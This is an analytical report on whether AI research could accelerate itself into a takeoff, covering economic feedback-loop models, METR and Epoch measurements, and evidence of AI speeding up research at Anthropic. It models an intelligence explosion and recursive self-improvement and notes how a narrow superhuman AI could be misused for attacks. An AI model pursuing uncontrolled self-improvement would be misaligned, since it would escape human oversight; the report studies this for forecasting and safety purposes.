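The acceleration in this example is gentle at first. The sum *s* + *rc* is 1.1, so the growth rate of efficiency rises by only about 7 per cent each time efficiency doubles. If efficiency was tripling each year at the start, it would rise 3.2-fold in the first year instead of threefold. No outsider could detect that difference, because the estimates of recent progress across the whole training process that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. A thousandfold improvement would take about 4.5 years, instead of 6.3 at a constant growth rate, and the growth rate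 would have doubled by then. A loop can therefore pass the test for some years before observers see anything they would call a surge.

Cunningham and colleagues do not think the core loop meets their model's threshold yet. They roughly estimate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently raised research productivity by 9 per cent, and the threshold is 15 per cent.

### Adding output and investment

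The investment loop enters when chips and data can grow along with output. The condition for acceleration now has three terms:

core loop + indirect economic loop + direct economic loop > 1

In the indirect economic loop, output funds training compute and data, which make AI more capable without new algorithms, and more capable AI raises output again. In the direct economic loop, output funds the computing power used to run experiments and AI researchers. This produces more discoveries, which make AI more capable. The model assumes that the flow of new chips and data rises in proportion to output.

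The table applies the condition to two cases with made-up elasticities. In one, output does not respond to AI, and in the other, it rises by 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in capabilities.

| Quantity | Output does not respond | Output responds |
|---|---|---|
| *s*: discoveries, from existing efficiency | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *r*: discoveries, from capabilities | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| *c*: capabilities, from efficiency | 0.5 | 0.5 |
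| *m*: capabilities, from training compute and data | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *x*: discoveries, from research computing power | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *y*: output, from capabilities | 0 | 0.5 |
| Core loop, *rc* / (1 − *s*) | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Indirect economic loop, *ym* | 0 | 0.4 |
| Direct economic loop, *yxc* / (1 − *s*) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Both totals exceed 1, but only with the core loop of 1.2 does research accelerate while output stays flat, as in a research-first takeoff. With a core loop of 0.4, the growth rate of research on a fixed stock of chips would fall by about 19 per cent each time efficiency doubled, so acceleration depends on output growing.

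The acceleration may depend quite sensitively on output. Since *y* appears in both economic terms, the total in the right-hand column is 0.4 + 1.4*y*, which exceeds 1 only if *y* is above about 0.43. If firms were slow to adopt AI and *y* was 0.4 instead of 0.5, the total would be 0.96 and the acceleration would not sustain itself. In a world like this one, slow diffusion could prevent the takeoff, because spending on chips would never become large enough to drive it. Slow diffusion is usually described only as a delay between better AI and higher output.

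The condition does not depend on how long each trip around the loop takes. A total of 1.1 would be the same whether a trip took a month or a decade, although the takeoffs would look very different. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower, and partly for that reason they leave them out of their calibration. If acceleration needs the economic terms, output should start rising well before the largest gains in capability, because chips and data centres take time to build. If the core loop is enough, the model does not require output to rise at all.

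### Why output might not respond

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, research can accelerate without economic output also accelerating, because the core loop includes only narrow capabilities, those useful for improving algorithms. Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much of each efficiency gain passes through to them, and on whether that share shrinks as efficiency rises.

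In the research-first example, the growth rate of efficiency rises by 7 per cent each time efficiency doubles. If each doubling also reduces the pass-through to broad capabilities by 13 per cent, the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 7 per cent with each doubling, even as research speeds up. This is because broad capabilities grow at the rate of efficiency growth multiplied by the pass-through, and 1.07 × 0.87 is about 0.93. In the model's notation, the pass-through has an elasticity of −0.2, which reduces the relevant sum from 1.1 to 0.9.

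The pass-through could shrink if ordinary scaling alone made AI better than people at optimising algorithms, but practical work needed data that nobody had. This is plausible, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

Uneven abilities could also stop the research loop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computing needs to zero, the total falls only by half, so efficiency doubles and then stops improving. Some processes also have a natural limit. Code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its theoretical speed can get only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They would expect bigger gains where results take few resources to check, such as in running finished models, and smaller gains in designing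 new architectures. Progress during a spurt could easily look like the start of a research-first takeoff. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know which parts of the training process were improving.

Another possibility is that better algorithms help only with more chips. Some past improvements did much more for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which, once algorithms get ahead of the available training compute, further improvements add nothing until the compute catches up. A software loop would then stall until someone bought more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their employers were planning large runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at the existing scale.

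### When "output" is one company's revenue

The economic loops require a growing budget but not a booming economy, because output in the model can be one company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues think this version of the loops is already under way. If the budget also includes money from investors, *y* measures how much more a company can raise and earn when its models improve.

If a company spends $30 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy and its models become twice as capable, then with *y* at 0.5 its budget rises by about 41 per cent, or $12 billion. The three terms are the same as in the right-hand column of the table, so the total is still 1.1 and capabilities accelerate. The extra spending equals only 0.04 per cent of GDP, so an economist who estimated *y* from the national accounts instead of the company's budget would get a figure close to zero, leave out both economic loops,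 and wrongly conclude that the total was 0.4.

In this case, capabilities surge before the wider economy changes much, but the core loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, so the acceleration would end if investors lost interest. Clearly accelerating capabilities and flat GDP are therefore weak evidence that AI research has become self-sustaining.

A company can run such a loop only while it is small compared with its suppliers. The reasoning assumes the company can buy more chips without raising their price much. That may be reasonable for one company, but less so when several try to buy a large share of the world's production at once. Extra money then buys fewer extra chips, at least until manufacturers build more factories, and the loop slows to the pace of construction. By then, the spending may also be large enough to appear in national investment figures, before AI has raised anyone's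 productivity.

### Models that put dates on takeoff

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model was an early attempt to estimate the timing of these loops. It combines spending on chips, better hardware and better algorithms into one measure, effective computing power. In the model, AI can do a larger share of human tasks as effective computing power grows. Davidson defined takeoff as the period from when AI could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years.

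Davidson's model has separate automation schedules for research and for the production of goods and services. If research tasks need less capable AI than other work does, research accelerates first and brings forward the date at which AI can do everything else. If they need more capable AI, the economy accelerates first. The difference between the schedules is an assumption, and Davidson had little data to base it on in 2023, when AI systems could do very little research unaided.

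Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) focuses on reinvestment in computing power. As effective computing power grows, AI automates more tasks, which raises output, and the people in the model choose how much of that output to consume and how much to invest in further progress. They look ahead, so they start buying chips before the gains arrive, although the model makes very rapid expansion expensive. Heavy investment comes first, and then output rises and pays for more investment, which is close to an economy-first takeoff. This result assumes that automated tasks produce valuable output soon after AI can do them. If adoption took ten years, forward-looking investors would have much less reason to spend early.

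Explosive growth doesn't strictly require research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic literature, finds that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. If a fully automated economy could increase its stock of machines by 20 per cent a year after replacing worn-out ones, output could grow by 20 per cent a year with no new ideas. That would be a purely economy-first takeoff. Because it requires robots that can do every physical job, it is a poor guide to the next few years.

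A newer model, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), combines research and the economy in one network. In the model, progress in one research sector can speed up progress in others, and higher output finances more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if each would be too weak alone.

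For example, suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the flow of new software ideas by 0.7 per cent, and a 1 per cent improvement in hardware raises the flow of new hardware ideas by 0.5 per cent. Software falls short of the threshold of 1 by 0.3 and hardware by 0.5, so neither would accelerate alone. Suppose also that a 1 per cent improvement in either field raises the flow of ideas in the other by 0.4 per cent. The pair accelerates if the product of the two spillovers (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) exceeds the product of the two shortfalls (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15), which it narrowly does. An observer who studied only software would miss this takeoff, because software's own feedback loop is too weak to produce it.

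In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The equations reach a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. The simulation assumes that research comes first, since people still do 95 per cent of the work outside software when it starts. It shows that such limited automation elsewhere might be enough to quickly turn a surge in software research into an economic explosion.

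Official statistics would probably show little sign of that explosion in advance. On the simplest curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, the growth rate doubles whenever the remaining time halves. If output grew by 3 per cent a year six years before that date, it would grow by 6 per cent with three years left, 12 per cent with 18 months left and 24 per cent with nine months left. The simulation need not follow this curve exactly, but most of the growth on any path to a singularity comes near the end. Six years is also long enough for factories and laboratories to change substantially, so the wider economy could start to speed up before the research surge had finished.

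Nobody expects anything to become infinite, but the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that models of this kind make even the approach to infinity look easier than it is. The usual equations make the speed of progress proportional to capability raised to some power. If the power is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and always has a singularity, meaning it reaches infinity at a finite date. Other equations give growth that stays faster than exponential forever without a singularity. In one of Ord's examples, each tenfold gain in capability adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it.

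Ord thinks too little attention has gone to generation time, the time developers take to build, train and test a successor. If this always takes six months, capability cannot become infinite by any particular date, however large each improvement is. If the time halves with every generation, from six months to three and then to six weeks, infinitely many generations fit into one year, so even modest improvements add up without limit. Because real training runs and experiments have some minimum length, Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can't shorten the cycle any further.

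The ordering also depends on generation time. A software loop with a cycle of a few months can outpace an investment loop with a cycle of several years, but only if the software loop is strong enough to accelerate. If it is weak, a short cycle makes it die out sooner. The research-first case therefore requires both a core loop above 1 and a cycle much shorter than the time it takes to build data centres. Evidence for one of these conditions is not evidence for the other.

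### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have made the most detailed case that output will respond slowly to AI. They model production as a set of tasks that are all essential. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, tasks complement each other, and total output stays finite even if the supply of one task is unlimited.

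Suppose there are ten equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one half. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the ten task outputs, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. If every task output is 1, total output is 1. If a machine then does one task in unlimited quantity, the reciprocal for that task falls from 1 to zero and the average falls from 1 to 0.9. Total output rises to 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, so fully automating a tenth of the tasks raises output by about 11 per cent.

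That figure is for the case where the people who used to do the automated task stay idle. If they instead move in equal numbers to the other nine tasks, each task gets 11 per cent more labour, and total output rises to 1.11 × 1.11, or about 1.23. The table gives the same calculation for larger shares.

| Share of tasks fully automated | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
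|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10 per cent | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 4 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 100 |
| 99 per cent | 100 | 10,000 |

Most of the gain from automation comes from the last few tasks. Automating the first half of tasks could multiply output by up to four, and going from 90 to 99 per cent could multiply it by up to 100. These figures are upper limits because they assume that machines do the automated tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost. If AI supplied unlimited amounts of something that makes up 2 per cent of the economy, such as one kind of business software, output would rise by only about 2 to 4 per cent. Growth in one small industry can therefore speed up dramatically while GDP barely changes, even if the whole economy uses what that industry makes.

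Jones and Tonetti (2026) tested this view of the economy on American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They found that about 87 per cent of the private business sector's growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. On this account, growth comes mainly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

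The paper then simulates the future, with automation speeding up both production and the search for ideas. In the March 2026 version, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes when machines take over the last weak links, but income becomes infinite only around 2060.

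The exact numbers deserve little weight. Jones and Tonetti call them preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated each year, a step they describe as heroic. The forecasts also changed considerably in two months. In their January draft, growth reached at least 5 per cent a year in every scenario within 75 years, and output was 4 per cent above its normal path by 2040 and 19 per cent above it by 2060. Both versions predicted a slow start, which follows from the weak links.

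Davidson and colleagues get a singularity within six years, and they report that bottlenecks do not change this result as long as automation advances fast enough. The calculation above shows why. With an elasticity of substitution of one half and workers who change tasks, output is limited to 1 divided by the square of the share of tasks that still need people. If that share shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the limit rises by about 2 per cent a year, which is unremarkable, but if the share halves every year, the limit quadruples every year with the same elasticity. Jones and Tonetti get slow growth mainly because they base the speed of automation on history, so someone who thinks AI will take over new tasks much faster than past machines did can accept their theory and reject their forecast.

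We can also learn little from their model about a research-first takeoff, because in it automation gradually speeds up production and the discovery of ideas across the whole economy, or across an economy that resembles one sector. The model doesn't include a small group of laboratories that could automate their own work decades before everyone else. If such laboratories existed, weak links would help to hide them, because research could advance quickly while the slowest tasks held back output.

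Jones (2026) adds in a companion paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that weak links may bring the dangers of AI sooner even as they delay its benefits. Large economic gains require automating nearly every link, but an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering and little else would raise GDP modestly, yet someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

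### Weak links inside the laboratory

Weak links could slow a research-first takeoff as well as an economy-first one, because AI research has them too. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same kind of task model to AI research, with the numbers of chips and researchers fixed. He objects to models that measure all research labour on one scale, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Such models also imply that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one.

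Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory gets an enormous amount of automated work but still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, leaving too little for each. The slower of the two limits overall progress, so a software loop can explode only if both are fast enough.

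Tadepalli expresses capability and efficiency each as a rate of return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For capability, he counts doublings in the most research the laboratory could do if computing power were unlimited. Both returns must exceed 1 for a software explosion. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, which would be just enough. The uncertainty is very wide, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, a software explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the draws.

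That 49 per cent is not the probability of a research-first takeoff. Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments or training can't slow progress in it. Erdil and Barnett expect such a shortage, and including it would lower the figure. The model also leaves out customers and investment, so a loop too weak to explode on the model's fixed stock of chips could still explode if revenue paid for more.

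The capability estimate relies on METR's measurements of the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete, and on an assumption about how many long tasks research involves. Efficiency was still weaker than capability in 80 per cent of the draws. On Tadepalli's numbers, the likelier obstacle to the software loop is that laboratories won't learn to run their automated researchers efficiently enough. People who doubt the loop more often point to judgement and research taste, which AI may be slow to acquire. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

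## Capability tests and experiments on research speed

In a research-first takeoff, AI models should improve faster and faster on tests, by more than growth in chips can explain. Public scores have risen faster since 2024 than before, but mostly at a steady rate. Anthropic's unreleased models appear to be improving about twice as fast as its models did before October 2025. It is less clear how much of that speed-up comes from AI's help with research, because the studies that measure research speed directly are small, out of date or based on people's impressions of their own work.

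### How the measures work

An ordinary benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. The statistical method behind it gives each AI model a capability *C*, and gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. It then assumes that

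score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the benchmark's steepness, meaning how quickly scores rise with capability, were 0.1, a model 10 points better would score 73 per cent, and one 20 points better would score 88 per cent. Epoch AI fits the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test.

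The size of an ECI point is arbitrary, but each doubling of training compute adds a fairly steady number of points. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, so a doubling adds about 4.5 points and a tenfold increase adds about 15. A straight line on the index already corresponds to exponential growth in compute, or to equivalent improvements in algorithms. Self-sustaining acceleration would make the line curve upwards and keep getting steeper.

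METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. As Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, the 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. In a simplified form,

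success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do half of all tasks that take a person 12 hours. Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR based its human times on a very small, unrepresentative group. METR itself has acknowledged that its tasks differ from real work in several ways: a computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. If these differences inflated every model's horizon by the same factor, the measured growth rate would still be right, but it would be too high if models were improving faster at test-like tasks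 than at ordinary ones.

### A single bend or continuing acceleration

According to Epoch AI, the best available ECI score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before it, at about 15 points a year instead of roughly 8. The rate has hardly changed since. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Another 90 per cent increase within two years would have raised the rate to about 28 points a year.

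A single upward bend in a capability trend is weak evidence for a research-first takeoff. A new training method, higher spending, or a one-time increase in researchers' speed from AI could also produce one. In a software loop, where better AI keeps speeding up AI research, the slope should keep rising.

Time horizons have grown faster. Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After revising its tasks in January 2026, it estimated that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes the revised pace as tenfold a year, and several later estimates are close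 to a doubling every four months, or eightfold a year.

Any further acceleration should show up in the newest and longest horizons, but these are also the least reliable. METR can measure a model well only if its task set includes some tasks the model can do and others it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, which covers about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. The next leading model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

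In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that the tasks are far from exhausted if models must succeed 80 or 95 per cent of the time. That is a fair reply to claims that Mythos had exceeded what the tasks can measure. Requiring a higher success rate would give METR more room to measure new models, and it is also more relevant to unsupervised work.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

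Public scores can miss an acceleration if a company has not yet released the models that show it. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, it found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

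Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The unreleased models matter to this result because, as Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace.

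The estimate also depends on choices that its confidence interval does not reflect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also warned that its index covers easily checked tasks and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

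Even a firm figure of 1.9 would not show that progress was still accelerating. It is the ratio of a single slope after October 2025 to a single slope before it, so a company that nearly doubled its pace that autumn and then held it steady would get the same figure. METR expected further acceleration because it saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for the next 12 months. But it was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

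Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, an outside organisation has now looked at a leading company's internal scores and found roughly the acceleration that a research-first takeoff would produce. That result would have been less likely if slow diffusion were the full explanation.

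### What could have caused it

Scores can rise without AI doing any research. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency in the main training stage triples each year. With a slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of natural-log growth, 4.5-fold compute growth and a tripling of efficiency should add 6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3), or about 17 points a year. The public ECI trend is 14 to 16 points a year, so ordinary growth in compute and human research would be enough to explain it.

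A single expensive model can also make progress seem to accelerate. If a company trained its next model with three times more compute than the trend, the model would gain an extra 7 points, about half a year's progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suspected that Mythos's score might come from a jump in compute that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating.

Companies can also move compute to a more productive use. They have recently spent much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. As long as reinforcement learning is a small part of the budget, spending on it can grow much faster than total spending. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that horizon growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share.

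This kind of training works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can on most benchmarks. Scores could therefore accelerate without equal progress in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is happening. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing much shorter horizons on real tasks than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. At an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in those extrapolations. Marcus suggests that many of the recent gains came from the tools around a model, such as programs that run and check its code.

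METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster. If compute growth is unchanged and the total pace doubles, the other contributions must have more than doubled. Using the general growth rates above, algorithms account for about 40 per cent of the index's rise, so algorithmic progress would have to run at about 3.4 times its old rate. Those rates are not Anthropic's own, and better training data may account for part of the increase. But the calculation suggests that either Anthropic's research has sped up a great deal or its index exaggerates the improvement.

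METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He points out that research needs computing power for experiments, and that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more. Faster growth in this spending would not show up as faster growth in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI's final training runs used only about 10 per cent of its R&D compute in 2024.

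Tadepalli illustrates the argument with a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, effective labour has to rise about 3.5-fold to double progress, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. If compute also doubles, labour only has to double. An observer who ignored the extra compute would credit AI with the whole change.

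The difference matters for distinguishing research-first from economy-first takeoff because the software loop has to work with a fixed stock of chips. Acceleration that depends on buying more research compute therefore belongs partly to the investment loop. AI may still be the ultimate cause, because its help makes the extra chips worth buying, but a company that could not pay for them would accelerate less.

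### Trials and surveys of developers

A randomised trial can avoid this attribution problem, because chance decides when AI is allowed. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools. The developers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

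The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, because the tools have improved greatly since. It was also a demanding test, because the developers already knew their code so well. In METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, returning developers instead took about 18 per cent less time with AI, although the confidence interval included no effect. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, and some withheld tasks they would have hated to do by hand. This probably made the measured benefit too small, and METR decided to change the design.

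The older finding about self-assessment has held up better. If experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up at all, surveys of uplift should be heavily discounted. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026, and their answers suggested that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic staff put the figure at about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. They may have better models and more practice with them, but they also work for the company that makes the product.

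According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October 2026 staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These estimates came from informal Slack polls. METR called them very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

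The surveys are still useful for showing a trend, because people in similar jobs, answering similar questions, have reported more uplift with each generation of models. Joel Becker, who led the 2025 trial, told Sky News that AI tools were probably "meaningfully speeding up" the people who build AI (Coast FM, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*). He did not think AI could yet improve itself.

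### Agents doing the research themselves

METR has also measured how much research AI agents can do on their own for a given amount of money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the measure, called the expenditure horizon, as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people with smaller budgets and less with larger ones. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, the measure combines the costs of human labour, running the agent and compute for experiments into a single amount.

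METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over about two years, 82 successive improvements cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. Using interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model, METR concluded that each 1 per cent gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

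Six AI models then started from a recent record, with up to $10,000 each to spend. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

The agents' task was close to what a software loop requires, since they were looking for ways to train a model with less computation. In mid-2026 the best of them could compete with people only on small budgets. The experiment covered one problem that people had already optimised heavily, and the cost of the human work is very uncertain. Repeating the experiment with each new model would be more informative than any single result, because the horizon should rise quickly in a research-first takeoff.

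The speedrun has a clear goal, while much of research is deciding what to try and what the results mean. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in both execution and taste, the judgement of what is worth trying. How well models execute also varies with the kind of problem. In the AI companies' own tests, recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but had low pass rates on complex debugging.

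An agent that can't run a whole project may still make a researcher much faster. Anthropic staff told METR in the autumn that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn the uplift figures into a test of whether research is accelerating itself. They split the core loop from their model into three factors, whose product must exceed 1:

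return to research × research productivity per ECI point × 6.5

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both in logarithms. Each is assumed to triple every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The figure of 6.5 is the ECI's response to better algorithms, which is assumed to equal its response to more training compute. Research productivity must therefore rise by more than 1/6.5, or 0.154, for each ECI point, which is the 15 per cent threshold.

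Suppose a model that scores one point higher makes research 15 per cent more productive. Algorithms eventually become about 15 per cent better than they would otherwise have been, which adds 6.5 × 0.15, or about one point. This gain is about as large as the first, so the loop sustains itself, and a larger increase in productivity would make it grow. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive to reach that threshold.

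To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave no clear uplift then and a fourfold uplift by 2026. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point. One extra point then leads to about 0.56 of a point on the next trip around the loop, 0.32 on the one after, and so on until the effect dies out. Uplift would have had to be nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

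Almost every input is uncertain. The threefold figure for algorithms comes from a 2024 study of the main training stage only, and other estimates for the whole process are higher. The figure for research effort is partly a guess, because companies don't publish how they divide their spending. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that effort is now growing faster than threefold a year. The threshold depends heavily on both growth rates. The fivefold growth in the last row is only an illustration.

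| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7 per cent |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23 per cent |

On the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress, 9 per cent a point would already be enough, but that figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold self-report is very likely an overestimate. It also concerns people's tasks, and labour is only one input to research. In Greenblatt's model, making labour four times as productive raises research output by 4^0.55, or about 2.1-fold, which is roughly 5 per cent a point. A twofold uplift, the top of METR's survey range, gives about 4 per cent a point even without that correction. The 9 per cent figure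 also combines data on two different models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The early models were too weak to help researchers, so making them somewhat better made no difference, while later models can start to do whole tasks. Whether the loop is accelerating now depends on the gain from the latest point, which could be well above the average for the previous 16.

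If uplift doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's newest internal model, as the October polls suggest, research would have passed the 15 per cent threshold as long as the new model was less than 4.5 ECI points better. At the ECI's recent public pace, a 4.5-point gain takes about four months. But this calculation relies on two informal polls and assumes that research speeds up as much as staff do. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a randomised trial that measured how much more people get done with a more capable model.

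## What AI companies disclose about their own research

Outsiders can see the earliest signs of a research-first takeoff only if companies report them. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on these signs in 2026, and most had risen steeply. The figures are good evidence that AI is taking over research tasks, but much weaker evidence that research has sped up.

### Code written by AI

The best-known figure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic counts merged code, which has passed review and become part of the company's codebase. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of this code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Google counts new code, and the same paper reports that AI generated 50 per cent of it by early 2026. Google writes software for many products unrelated to AI research,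 so its figure could rise just as easily in an economy-first takeoff.

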